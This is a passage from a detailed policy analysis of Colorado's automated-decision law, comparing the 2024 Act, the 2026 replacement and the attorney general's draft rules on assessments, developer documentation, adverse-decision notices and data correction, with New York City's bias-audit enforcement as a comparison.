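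In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed requiring more detailed records of human reviews. When someone asks for a review, the deployer would have to record who conducted it and when, the reviewer's authority and training, the evidence available, the result and the written reasons for it. The attorney general could use these records to spot, for example, a reviewer who had confirmed 300 rejections in a row, each within two minutes. But the records would cover only people who asked for a review, and many people who have lost an apartment or a job will not ask for one.

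### What other laws still require

The Colorado Privacy Act still requires a business to complete a data protection assessment before it profiles people in a way that creates a reasonably foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact, and the attorney general can ask to see the assessment. This requirement is similar to the discrimination part of the impact assessment in the 2024 act.

That law mainly covers businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Colorado residents a year, or 25,000 if they also earn money from selling it. Its definition of a consumer excludes employees and job applicants. The 2026 Act lifts that exclusion for the right to correct data, but not for assessments. A national landlord that scores tenants may therefore still need an assessment, while a Denver property manager with 2,000 applicants a year does not. An employer does not need one for software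 that scores job applicants, however many apply.

California's privacy regulations require a risk assessment before a business uses automated technology for significant decisions, and they protect workers and job applicants. But the thresholds that Zweifel-Keegan describes leave out many smaller businesses, and an employer whose recruiters properly analyze each score the software produces may not need an assessment for that use. The regulations protect Californians, so a Colorado applicant benefits only if an employer uses the same software in both states and makes any resulting fixes in both.

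Colorado's separate statute for insurers also calls for a risk management framework. Together, these laws leave out employers that hire only in Colorado and most mid-sized landlords. The 2024 Act would have covered both groups if they had fifty or more employees.

### Whether the assessments were worth their cost

Business groups criticized the 2024 Act for its broad risk management obligations and its impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*. Part of the problem was duplication. If 1,000 landlords license the same scoring software and each spends 30 hours a year on an assessment, they spend 30,000 hours in total, much of it restating what the software company has already told them. The company could test its product once, using data from all its customers, and would probably learn more, because a landlord with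 40 applicants a year, three of them veterans, can't tell much from its own data.

But the software company cannot assess all of the score's effects alone, because each landlord chooses its own cut-off. A score that causes little harm with a cut-off of 60 may exclude far more disabled applicants with a cut-off of 75. A landlord may also combine the score with its own rule, such as a minimum period in one job, and only the landlord sees the combined result.

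The vagueness of the standards is a better argument for removing these duties. A company could not have been sure that it had complied, whether it wrote a three-page assessment or paid consultants to write eighty pages, and the longer document would not necessarily have protected applicants any better. Rules from the attorney general could have fixed some of this, for example by requiring large deployers to compare approval rates in a standard way.

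Nobody in the dispute has offered much data on compliance costs. In October, Crenshaw objected that Weiser's office had published no quantitative analysis of what businesses would spend to comply with the rules under the 2026 Act. The criticism is fair, but it concerns the replacement law, which business groups had wanted partly because they expected it to cost less.

The main argument for keeping assessments is that they can reveal problems before anyone is harmed. A landlord who asks how tenant-screening software treats employment gaps before buying it can have the setting changed or choose another product. If the question comes up two years later, the landlord may already have turned away hundreds of people, and an explanation or a human review will not get them the apartments they applied for. An assessment also gives the buyer a reason to ask hard questions before the sale, when the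 seller is most eager to please.

On balance, the draft removes a protection, though a weaker one than the 2024 Act's supporters often implied. Of the duties it removes, the annual review was the one worth keeping, in a more precise form and only for organizations with enough applicants to produce meaningful numbers. New York City's experience with a similar requirement for hiring shows that such a review can go wrong in many ways.

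### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity and calculates an "impact ratio," which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. Employers must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum.

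*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only nineteen audits linked to New York City's law in its first six months. That is very few for a city of that size, but it does not show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many used a covered tool.

New York City's narrow threshold makes it harder to find out whether employers are complying with its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters give more weight to interviews and publish nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that is ignoring the law.

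The best evidence on enforcement comes from the New York State Comptroller, who audited the responsible city agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's report of December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective." DLA Piper gives the main findings:

- The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.
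- When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency.
- The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

The 17 problems were only potential violations, and one company may have accounted for more than one. Still, the difference between 1 and 17 is larger than a few borderline cases could explain, which suggests that officials without the right expertise can read a bias audit and miss its flaws. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advised employers to expect stronger enforcement.

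A properly conducted audit can also miss discrimination. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. They also largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identified further problems with data requirements, data reliability and the choice of metrics. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest but also know the practical difficulties.

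The choice of metric matters most for tools that give each candidate a score. New York City first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a technical paper on the two tests, found that both can underestimate bias, in theoretical examples and in data from a real recruitment system.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which looks fair. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men. The interview rate is 18 percent for men and 2 percent for women, so the ratio for the employer's actual selections is about 0.11, which would not appear in the published audit.

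These findings don't show whether the audits reduced discrimination, because none of the studies compared hiring before and after the law or between employers with and without an audit. Some employers may have fixed or dropped a tool before an auditor saw it, and a count of published audits wouldn't show that benefit.

New York's experience is also an imperfect guide to the 2024 Act, which did not require an independent auditor, a public summary of each assessment or a particular metric. A deployer could have chosen a better test than the median comparison, such as one at its own cut-off, or no test, and outsiders would rarely have seen the result. If New York's officials overlooked problems in 32 published audits, Colorado's would probably have struggled with thousands of private assessments written in different ways.

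That is a reason to doubt the value of the 2024 Act's paperwork, but the misrouted calls also raise a concern about the March draft. Without reports from businesses or assessments to inspect, the attorney general would depend heavily on complaints from people who suspect that something is wrong with a notice or explanation they received.

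## What developers must tell deployers

A landlord who licenses scoring software normally can't see how it arrives at a score, so all three texts require the developer to supply documentation. Much of the documentation required by the 2024 Act was meant to help deployers assess a system for discrimination. The March draft requires shorter documentation, mostly about using the software properly and explaining its results.

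### The two lists

The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's 2024 requirements with the list in the AI Policy Working Group's draft. The 2026 Act repeats the draft's list almost word for word, but specifies that the categories of training data include personal data.

| Subject | 2024 Act | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Purpose, benefits, reasonably foreseeable uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses | Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses |
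| Training data | High-level summaries of the type of data | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them |
| Limitations and risks | Known or reasonably foreseeable ones, including risks of discrimination | Known ones, including when not to use the system |
| Instructions | How to use the system, how not to use it, and how a person should monitor it | Use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review |
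| Help with the deployer's own duties | Information for the risk program, impact assessment and notices | Information for notices and explanations |
| Testing before release | How the developer evaluated performance and the mitigation of discrimination | Not required |
| Data governance | How the developer checked its data sources for suitability and bias | Not required |
| Mitigation | Steps taken to reduce the risk of discrimination | Not required |
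| Impact assessment materials | Model cards, dataset cards or similar documents, as far as feasible | Not required |
| Public statement | On the developer's website or in a public inventory | Not required |
| New versions | No general duty to notify deployers | Notice of material updates |

Suppose the company that makes the tenant-scoring software tested it on 50,000 old applications, found that women scored six points lower on average, and halved the penalty for gaps in employment. Under the 2024 Act, the property manager in Denver would have received a description of the test, the checks on the data and the change to the penalty. Under the draft, the company has to disclose the difference in scores only if it knows that some of the difference remains. It does not have to describe the test or the fix.

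The description of training data probably helps deployers least. A landlord who reads "credit records, rental histories and court filings" still can't tell how accurate the records are. In its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law asked for enough detail to give deployers "a meaningful understanding of the data," including whether any of it is biometric or otherwise sensitive.

The instructions for human review are new and more useful. Someone who reviews a rejection must understand the main factors behind the score, which often only the developer can explain. Under the August rules, the instructions should cover, as appropriate, how to find those factors for a particular decision and how to collect and analyze aggregate data about the system. A software company might therefore have to show a landlord how to compare approval rates for men and women, even though the landlord has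 no duty to make the comparison.

The public statement would have listed the types of high-risk systems a developer offered and summarized how the developer managed the risk of discrimination. The developer would have had to keep it accurate and update it within ninety days of a substantial modification. Most of these statements would probably have been short and vague, but anyone could have read them, including a landlord still comparing products. That landlord is not yet a deployer, so has no right to the documentation under any of the three texts.

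### From foreseeable risks to known ones

The 2024 Act required developers to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations and risks, while the draft requires them to disclose only known ones. Suppose a company sells landlords software that subtracts points for gaps in employment, and it has never compared men's and women's scores. The 2024 Act would still have required the company to warn landlords, because a careful developer could foresee that the deduction would disadvantage women. Under the draft, the company can answer that it knows of no such risk.

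The proposal weakens the incentive to test, because a developer must tell every customer about a problem it finds but has nothing to report if it doesn't test. Under the 2024 Act, a developer that skipped testing would still have had to disclose foreseeable risks, and its documentation would have had an awkward gap where the evaluation should be.

Lawsuits and demands from large customers still give developers some reason to test. The narrower wording could also make disclosures more useful. Under the broader wording, a developer worried about missing a foreseeable risk might list every risk it could think of, and a landlord would struggle to find the ones that mattered.

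But the working group could have applied a "should have known" standard to risks, as it did to updates. Its draft requires notice of an update that the developer "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to affect the system's results.

In its August notice of proposed rules, Attorney General Weiser's office, the Colorado Department of Law, asked whether developers should have to disclose the method and results of any testing, and whether they should have to say so if they had done none. The August draft rules contain neither requirement. They do require the disclosures to give deployers accurate expectations of the tool's known limitations and risks, and to identify the types of consequential decisions for which it is and is not suitable.

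A rule requiring developers to disclose that they have not tested a product would take little effort to follow and would restore much of the lost incentive to test. It also fits the statute fairly well, because developers always know whether they have tested a product, and a lack of testing is arguably a known limitation. A rule requiring full test reports would be easier to challenge, since the legislature had just removed the duty to describe evaluations.

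### Notice of updates

The March draft handles new versions of a system better than the 2024 Act. The 2024 Act required deployers to reassess a system after a substantial modification, but did not expressly require the developer to tell them about the change.

Under the draft, a developer must notify deployers of three kinds of change "within a reasonable time":

- A material update, meaning a new version, patch or changed setting that is likely to materially affect the system's results or its stated use.
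- An intentional and substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use.
- A change to the intended use, the limitations or the measures that reduce risk.

The software company makes a material update if it starts scoring applicants on their social media posts, because that changes the scores. It makes a substantial modification if it adapts the product to choose building caretakers. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu is neither. The developer must report changes to its risk mitigations, even though the draft never requires it to describe the mitigations themselves.

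Neither the draft nor the 2026 Act defines a reasonable time or requires notice before the new version goes live. A landlord could use a changed scoring formula for some weeks without knowing it.

The 2026 Act lets developers publish the details in public release notes if they directly notify each deployer that the notes are out. An email with a link would be enough. This suits companies that update their software often, and it makes some information public again, though only about changes.

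### Trade secrets

The 2024 Act let a developer withhold trade secrets, information that state or federal law protects, and anything that would create a security risk for the developer, and the developer did not have to tell the deployer it had done so. The draft drops the security exception and requires the developer to tell the deployer when it withholds information.

Without the notice, a landlord might assume that a short list of limitations is complete. But the duty to give notice appears in the paragraph on information that deployers need for their notices to applicants, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to, say, a missing category of training data.

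The 2026 Act kept the duty to notify but removed the sentence exempting trade secrets from disclosure. It instead requires developers to supply the documentation in a form that protects trade secrets. This wording suggests that a developer should rewrite a sensitive passage before considering omitting it.

Under the August rules, a developer may withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and must state its legal authority for withholding anything the section requires. If it withholds trade secrets, it must still provide enough information to meet the statute's requirements. The software company could keep secret that it deducts exactly eight points for a gap in employment, but it could not use that secret to justify hiding that gaps lower the score.

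When a developer withholds information, applicants are affected too. Under the 2026 Act, a landlord must give a rejected applicant details such as the sources of personal data only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information. According to Crenshaw, the October draft would have required landlords to name those sources and presumed that they knew their vendors' sources. This would have given landlords good reason to demand a list from the software company.

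### Who is a developer

The 2024 law defined a developer as anyone doing business in Colorado who developed an AI system or deliberately modified one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under the draft, someone who modifies a system would instead count as a developer if the modification changed the system's use.

Suppose a landlord pays a consultant to add a penalty for employment gaps to tenant-scoring software. Under the 2024 Act, the consultant would be a developer because the change creates a new risk for women. Under the draft, the change would not be a substantial modification because the software is still for tenant screening. The consultant might still be a developer if the penalty counts as a component designed for a covered tool, but the draft does not define "component".

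The draft's three exclusions from the definition each have a sensible purpose and an uncertain edge.

The exclusion for internal use also covers a company's affiliates. But a hotel chain that supplies a hiring tool to independently owned franchises is probably a developer, because it has made the tool available to other businesses for decisions about people. The 2026 Act adds an exclusion for research tools that play no part in a real consequential decision, so a university can build a tenant-scoring tool for a study without writing documentation for landlords.

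**Modification by others.** If a reseller turns the tenant score into a tool for choosing caretakers, the reseller must document the new use. But read literally, the exclusion means the original company no longer counts as a developer, even for landlords who use the unmodified product. A court is unlikely to accept that reading.

The exclusion for unknowing integration depends on actual knowledge, so a firm that sells eviction data through a distributor has a reason not to ask who the final customers are. A "should have known" standard would have removed that reason.

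### Tools sold for consequential decisions

The draft requires developers to provide documentation and update notices only for tools "marketed, advertised, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed" to materially influence a consequential decision. Under the 2024 Act, a customer's use could make a system high-risk regardless of what the developer intended.

A company can meet this test with a single sales page. If it advertises a general data-analysis program as a way to "find your best applicants," it must give the documentation to any employer who uses the program for that purpose. It doesn't have to if it says nothing about hiring and the employer comes up with that use independently.

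The word "configured" is less clear, because the draft does not specify whose configuration counts. An employer who sets up the program to rank applicants could argue that it was configured for hiring. The liability section refers to uses configured "by the developer." A court would probably read the same limit into the documentation duty, since the other words on the list mostly describe what a seller does.

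Under the 2026 Act, the whole section on developers applies to tools intended for consequential decisions. It also applies when a developer learns that customers are using its tool for such decisions in a way consistent with the tool's intended and contracted uses. The draft applied a similar test only to record-keeping. The legislature also kept the narrower marketing test, so a company that learns that customers use its general program for hiring may have to keep records without having to give those customers documentation.

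### A language model, a hiring product and a repurposed chatbot

Under the draft, a company that sells access to a general-purpose language model owes no documentation if it markets the model only for general use. But if its contract with a hiring software vendor names candidate ranking as the purpose, the company becomes the developer of a component and knows how that component will be used.

The draft then requires the model company to supply documentation to "each deployer," meaning the employers who buy the vendor's product, but it does not mention the vendor. The 2024 Act covered the vendor too, because it required documentation for other developers as well as deployers. The 2026 Act leaves more room for doubt because it covers only deployers of a covered ADMT "developed by the developer." The model company could argue that it developed a model and that the vendor developed the ADMT.

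The August rules were an attempt to close this gap. They define a "midstream developer" as a business that builds somebody else's covered ADMT into its own product, such as a company that builds an application on other companies' language models. A midstream developer must reasonably obtain the upstream documentation and make it available to its customers. But the rules do not require the model company to give the midstream developer anything, and they appear to apply only if the customer configures the product further before using it. If the model company is not legally a developer, it may have no documentation to pass on.

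The hiring vendor sells a product for ranking applicants, so it clearly owes employers everything on the list. It can describe the data it used to adapt the model, but may know little about the data used to build the original model. If the model company releases a new version and the vendor switches to it, the ranking of applicants may change. The vendor must notify employers if it should realize that such a change is likely.

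Some vendors run the software themselves and send the employer only a ranked list. The 2026 Act does not address this arrangement directly. In August, Weiser's office asked whether the rules should require these vendors to help the employer meet its duties, and who should be responsible when a staffing agency operates the tool and deals with the applicants.

An employer might give a general chatbot standing instructions to score résumés, even though the chatbot maker's policy forbids it. That employer is probably a deployer, but it is not a developer as long as it doesn't provide the tool to anyone else.

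Because the maker never sold the chatbot for hiring, nobody has to give the employer any documentation, and the maker can hardly write instructions for a use it forbids. But the employer badly needs documentation for this use. If a rejected applicant asks for a human review, the reviewer must understand the chatbot's material limitations and the main factors behind the score. The employer will have to work those out for itself or stop using the chatbot for hiring.

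## Notices to people before and after a decision

Rental applicants don't see the software company's documentation unless the property manager shares it with them. The 2024 Act would have required the manager to explain the software to every applicant before deciding, and to give reasons to everyone it refused. It also would have required a public statement on the manager's website and a disclosure to people dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. The March draft makes the notice before the decision much shorter and moves most of the detail to a notice for people who got a bad result.

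### Before the decision

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly required a deployer to tell each person, before making a decision about them, that a high-risk system would make the decision or be a substantial factor in it. The deployer also had to state the system's purpose and the nature of the decision, describe the system in plain language, give its own contact details, and explain how to find the statement on its website. The property manager in Denver might have written that the company uses software to predict whether applicants will pay their rent, and that staff use the score to decide who gets a lease.

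The manager had to give this information directly to each applicant, in every language the company ordinarily uses for contracts and similar material. The manager could post the information instead only if they could not reach the applicant directly.

The notice also had to include information, "if applicable," about the right to opt out of profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from personal data. That right comes from the Colorado Privacy Act, and the 2024 Act only required deployers to mention it. The right probably would not have applied to the Denver manager, whose 2,000 applicants a year fall far below the Privacy Act's usual threshold, or to anyone applying for a job.

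The March draft drops the opt-out information from the notice, but people keep the right to opt out of profiling. The Colorado Department of Law's rule *Profiling Opt-Out Transparency* also remains in place. It applies to businesses covered by the Privacy Act that profile people for decisions about housing, loans, insurance and other important services. A national landlord, for example, would still have to explain its profiling, but not in the same notice.

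The AI Policy Working Group's draft requires a deployer to give "clear and conspicuous notice" that it uses covered ADMT for consequential decisions, and to explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice near the point where people deal with the business is enough. The property manager could put one sentence beside the button that submits a rental application: "We use automated tools to help decide applications." An applicant who reads it would not learn that the tool produces a score or what the score predicts.

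It is also unclear what more an applicant could find out before a decision. The notice must explain how to obtain the "additional information described in this section," but the section describes that information only as something people can request after an adverse outcome. A manager could probably tell an applicant who asked earlier to wait. Still, learning that software will process the application might lead an applicant to mention a known mistake in their credit report.

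The 2026 Act requires deployers to give notice "prior to" using the tool, while the draft said only "when" they use it. A landlord who scores applicants on Monday and posts the notice on Tuesday is too late. The notice must also refer to a decision affecting the reader, but the legislature still lets deployers post one notice for everybody, which can't be very specific.

A posted notice suits people who apply for something. It works less well in the August draft rules' example of a bank that uses software to send overdue accounts to a debt collector, because the customer hasn't asked for a decision and may not visit the bank's website before the bank makes one.

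California requires more before the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must give its notice by the time it collects the personal information it plans to process. It must explain which kinds of information affect the tool's output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what part a person plays, and how it will decide about people who opt out. Someone could use these details to choose whether to apply.

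### The statement on the deployer's website

The 2024 Act's website statement would have been useful to people who had not applied for anything. It had to summarize the types of high-risk systems the deployer used and how it managed the foreseeable risk of discrimination from each. It also had to describe "in detail" the nature, source and extent of the information the deployer collected and used. A renter could have compared two landlords' statements before paying an application fee, and a researcher could have collected hundreds of statements to find out which industries used which tools.

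These statements would have left gaps. Small deployers were mostly exempt, and a business could withhold trade secrets. Businesses also chose their own wording, and many would probably have offered only general assurances about fairness. But neither the March draft nor the 2026 Act replaces the statements. The posted notice is also public, but a business can meet that requirement without describing its tools or data.

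### Telling people they are dealing with AI

The 2024 Act's last disclosure requirement applied even when no consequential decision was involved. If an AI system was intended to interact with consumers, they had to be told that it was AI, unless that would have been obvious to a reasonable person. The duty covered, for example, a landlord's chatbot that answered texts about apartment viewings under the name Emma, and even a chatbot that only gave out office hours.

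The wording of the disclosure duty was narrower than its purpose. The duty fell on "a deployer or other developer," and the Act defined a deployer as someone who used a high-risk system. Under a literal reading, a shop whose only AI was a chatbot bought from another company might not have had to disclose it, although the seller did.

The working group left this duty out of its draft. The legislature covered the subject in a separate law, the Chatbot Safety Act, which it passed in May 2026 and which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General, the act requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are interacting with AI, not humans. The August draft rules describe an operator as a company that "develops and offers" a chatbot to the public, including by licensing it to others. Under that definition, the duty to disclose would seem to fall on the company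 that built Emma, not on a landlord who only licensed it.

### What counts as an adverse outcome

The 2024 Act required an explanation when a decision was "adverse to the consumer" but did not define the phrase. The March draft defines two kinds of adverse outcome. The first is a decision that denies, ends, revokes or materially reduces a person's access to an opportunity or service, or their eligibility, selection or pay. The second is a price or other term materially worse than similarly situated people received, if it is likely to limit or fundamentally alter the person's access.

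Refusing a lease fits the first definition. Approving the applicant but asking for a deposit of three months' rent might fit the second, depending partly on which applicants are compared. Suppose the landlord asks for that deposit from everyone who scores below 70. An applicant who scores 65 gets the same terms as everyone else below 70, so the landlord could argue that nobody similarly situated did better. If that argument worked, a landlord could avoid most notices about terms by sorting people into groups first. A court would more likely compare applicants for similar apartments, as Weiser's office did in its August example of a $2,500 deposit.

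The 2026 Act excludes routine scheduling unless it materially influences pay or access to something else the law covers. A supermarket owes no notice if software moves a cashier from Tuesday to Thursday, but it probably does if software cuts the cashier's week from 40 hours to 25, because the cashier loses more than a third of their pay. The exclusion addresses CCIA's reasonable concern that a broad reading would cover shift assignments and schedule changes, and that businesses would then have to send so many notices that the law's protections would suffer.

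### A rental application refused on January 15, 2027

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment in Denver on January 11, 2027. Software gives her a score of 48 out of 100, mainly because a data company has attached another woman's 2024 eviction to her file. Staff reject anyone below 60, so the manager refuses her application on January 15.

The manager must send a notice within thirty days, by February 14. That is a Sunday, so a careful manager would send it by Friday, February 12. The March draft gives thirty calendar days without stating when they begin, but the 2026 Act counts them from the decision. Under the August draft rules, the manager meets the deadline by mailing or emailing the notice on time, even if it arrives later.

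The table compares what the applicant would learn, supposing for the first column that the 2024 Act had stayed in force.

| Information | 2024 Act | March draft | 2026 Act with the August draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | What the software is for and what the manager uses it to decide | That the manager uses such software | As in the draft |
| Deadline for the notice of refusal | None stated | February 14 | February 14 |
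| Reasons for the refusal | The principal ones | Not expressly required | The principal ones, "with specificity" |
| Her score | Not expressly required | Not expressly required | 48 out of 100 |
| The software's part | How, and how much, it contributed | Its role | Its role, and that of any human reviewer |
| Types and sources of data | In the explanation | On request | On request, with each source named |
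| Name, version and developer of the software | Not required | On request | On request |

A fixed deadline is an improvement, because the applicant could have waited months under the 2024 Act without a clear violation of it. But thirty days is a long time for someone looking for a home. By February 14 the manager has probably rented the apartment to someone else, and the applicant may have lost other apartments because of the same mistaken eviction record.

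### The software's role and the reasons for a decision

Under the March draft, the manager could send a notice like this: "We refused your application for Apartment 12. Scoring software rated your application, and we considered the rating in making our decision." The notice plainly describes the decision and the role of the software. But the applicant still doesn't know that an eviction caused the refusal, so she has no reason to suspect that the manager has confused her with someone else.

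The 2024 Act required the manager to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision, including how and to what degree the system contributed. It did not specify how precise the reasons had to be, so a manager might have offered only "your tenant score was too low." But an applicant would have had a good argument that this described the result rather than the reason for it.

The March draft probably does not require the first notice to give the software's reasons. The software's role could be read to include them, because it affected this decision by penalizing an eviction. But applicants can request further information only about the software and the types, categories and sources of data, which does not include reasons either. It would be odd if the short first notice had to explain more than the details people must ask for. The working group also knew the 2024 wording and chose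 different wording.

A description of the software's role has some value. An applicant who reads only that her income was too low can't tell whether an employee looked at her pay stubs or software rejected her. The 2024 Act required both the reason for the decision and the software's role, and the draft keeps only the description of the role, which is less useful for finding a mistake.

The draft also makes it a little easier for deployers to withhold information. Like the 2024 Act, it lets a deployer omit trade secrets and legally protected information if the deployer notifies the person, but the deployer no longer has to give a basis for withholding it. A deployer can also leave out anything that would compromise a legally required fraud prevention or anti-money laundering program.

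The Colorado General Assembly kept the word "role" in the 2026 Act but narrowed what people can learn on request. It dropped the draft's requirement to include details that the deployer reasonably knew without the developer's help. A manager who knows which court database the eviction records came from could arguably leave that out if the developer never mentioned it.

### What the August draft rules add

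In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed bringing the principal reasons back. Under its draft rules, a deployer must describe them specifically and cannot just cite its internal standards or policies. Several further requirements apply where they are relevant:

- If a reason rests on an inference, the notice must identify the inference and the personal data behind it.
- If it rests on a score or profile, the notice must include the score and the data behind it.
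- If one fact led to automatic rejection, such as a credit score of 580, the notice must identify that fact.
- If information was missing, the notice must list what the deployer would need to make a decision.
- If the decision changes something the person already has, such as a subsidy, the notice must give the date of the change.

The manager would have to send the woman in Denver a notice something like this: "We refused your application because your tenant score was 48 out of 100 and we reject scores below 60. The main reason for the score was an eviction in 2024." She would know at once from the notice that something was wrong.

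The August rules include sample wording for several kinds of decisions. The samples vary a good deal in how much they would help.

| Decision | Reasons in the sample notice | What the person still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A student gets half of the tuition, $16,850, when the full award also covers room and board | Income, bank statements and high school grades | Whether the income was too high or the grades were too low |
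| A private high school rejects an applicant | Middle school record, and inferences about future performance from social media | Which posts the school used and what it inferred from them |
| An organization refuses to help a home buyer with closing costs | Income above the program's limit of $75,000 | What income figure the organization used |
| An insurer denies a home insurance claim | Earlier claims, and inferences from location about future claims | Which earlier claims counted |
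| An employer refuses a promotion | Six years of performance evaluations and a technical test score | What scores the employer wanted |

The closing cost example is the best of these, because a buyer who earns $68,000 would immediately see the organization's mistake. The high school example arguably falls short of the rules, which require the deployer to "explain and identify" each inference. A family that learns only that the school made inferences from social media cannot tell whether the school looked at the right child's account.

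In the insurance example, an outside company runs the software and processes the claims, but the insurer must send the notice. This is sensible, since the customer has a contract with the insurer and may never have heard of the other company.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill on the October draft, explains why a notice should give a reason and not just a category of data. An applicant who reads that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to check. If the employer writes that it counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a tool's output from the organization's reasons for acting on it. In the Denver case, the eviction explains the score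 of 48, but the refusal also depends on the manager having set the cut-off at 60.

Under the August rules, a deployer that has two ways to contact someone, such as email and regular mail, must use both, and printed notices need at least 12-point type. The deployer must make the extra details about the software and the data available immediately through a link, or within ten business days if the person asks by email. If the woman in Denver sends an email on February 16, the manager has until March 2 to provide them, more than six weeks after refusing her application.

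The August rules return to something like the 2024 standard on languages, requiring notices to be available in the languages the business already uses with consumers. The March draft and the 2026 Act require notices that are reasonably accessible to people with limited English, which might oblige a landlord who works only in English to provide a translation.

Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act, publishes draft rules* (2026) lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the parts of the 2024 Act that the new law omits. This is accurate for the notice before a decision and the website statement, but much less accurate for the notice after a refusal if the final rules resemble the August draft. Under that draft, the notice would give the applicant more information than the 2024 Act expressly required.

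### Whether the requirements are feasible

Fisher Phillips described the August rules as going "well beyond the statute," and the requirement to give principal reasons is probably the clearest example. The legislature had just replaced a law that required principal reasons with one that does not mention them, so a business could argue that Weiser cannot restore that requirement by rule. In Weiser's favor, the legislature ordered rules to make the content of these notices more specific, and it wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions," which a notice without reasons hardly provides. I think a court could accept Weiser's position, but a challenge would still have a real chance of succeeding.

 

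Under the August rules, deployers such as employers and landlords must also be able to explain accurately how a tool influenced their decision, so they would have to stop relying on a tool that its supplier can't explain. Lenders have had a similar duty for decades. Federal rules require them to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they use scoring models. The requirement is harder to meet with a language model that ranks résumés, because the explanation it generates may not match what determined the ranking.

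In hiring, an applicant ranked 34th out of 200 may have no particular weakness and be rejected only because 33 people ranked higher. None of the August examples includes wording for this. The employer could at least name the factors on which the applicant scored lowest compared with the people it interviewed. If it hires one person and has email and postal addresses for the other 199, it might have to send 398 messages, which is a fair argument for accepting email alone.

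The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected, among other things, to the October draft's requirement to name every source of personal data, including indirect sources. Crenshaw called this infeasible for businesses with many suppliers and warned that tracing each source could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. The Chamber would let deployers list categories such as "public records," or at most require them to name the company that supplied the data directly. It argued that the statute would not need to mention categories if deployers had to name every source.

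The textual argument is weak because the statute calls for the "types, categories, and sources of personal data." An eviction record is a category of data and the company that sold it is a source, so a deployer can disclose both without repeating itself. The practical objection is stronger for data that has passed through several brokers. A reasonable compromise would be to name the direct supplier in every case, and earlier sources where the deployer can identify them. The woman in Denver needs at least the direct supplier's name, because otherwise the same false eviction record will turn up in her next application.

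EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the rules a positive step but wanted them stricter. Requiring detailed notices does not help an applicant if her landlord decides that the law does not cover its tool and sends her nothing. She may never learn how the software scored her.

Nobody yet knows how many people will read these notices or act on them, since the first ones are not due until January 2027. People probably give more attention to a letter about their own refusal than to a sentence beside an application button, which is a reason to put the detail in the later notice. Some people who would read a letter will not follow a link, so there is also reason to put the main explanation in the letter itself. Businesses could count how many people follow the link and how many then report a mistake, but the 2026 Act does not require them to.

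## Correcting data and asking for human review

The woman in Denver now knows that she lost the apartment because of someone else's eviction. She needs the property manager to correct her file and then decide again. The 2024 Act, the March draft and the 2026 Act all cover both steps, but they differ on which mistakes she can have corrected and when the manager can refuse to have a person reconsider her application.

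| | 2024 Act | March draft | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data a person can correct | Any incorrect personal data the system processed | Factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data | As in the draft |
| Opinions, predictions and scores | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| When correction is available | After an adverse decision | After any decision that used the tool | After an adverse outcome |
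| A second look at the decision | The deployer must offer an appeal | The person "may request" review and reconsideration | The deployer "shall provide" the opportunity |
| Limit on human review | "If technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" | As in the draft |
| Standards for the reviewer | None | A definition of meaningful human review | Nearly the same definition |

### Which mistakes a person can correct

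In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly gave people the chance to correct "any incorrect personal data" that a system had processed in reaching an adverse decision. That covered facts, such as an eviction or an income figure, and probably also judgments that other people supplied. If a former landlord had wrongly rated a tenant as a late payer and the software used that rating, the tenant could have challenged it.

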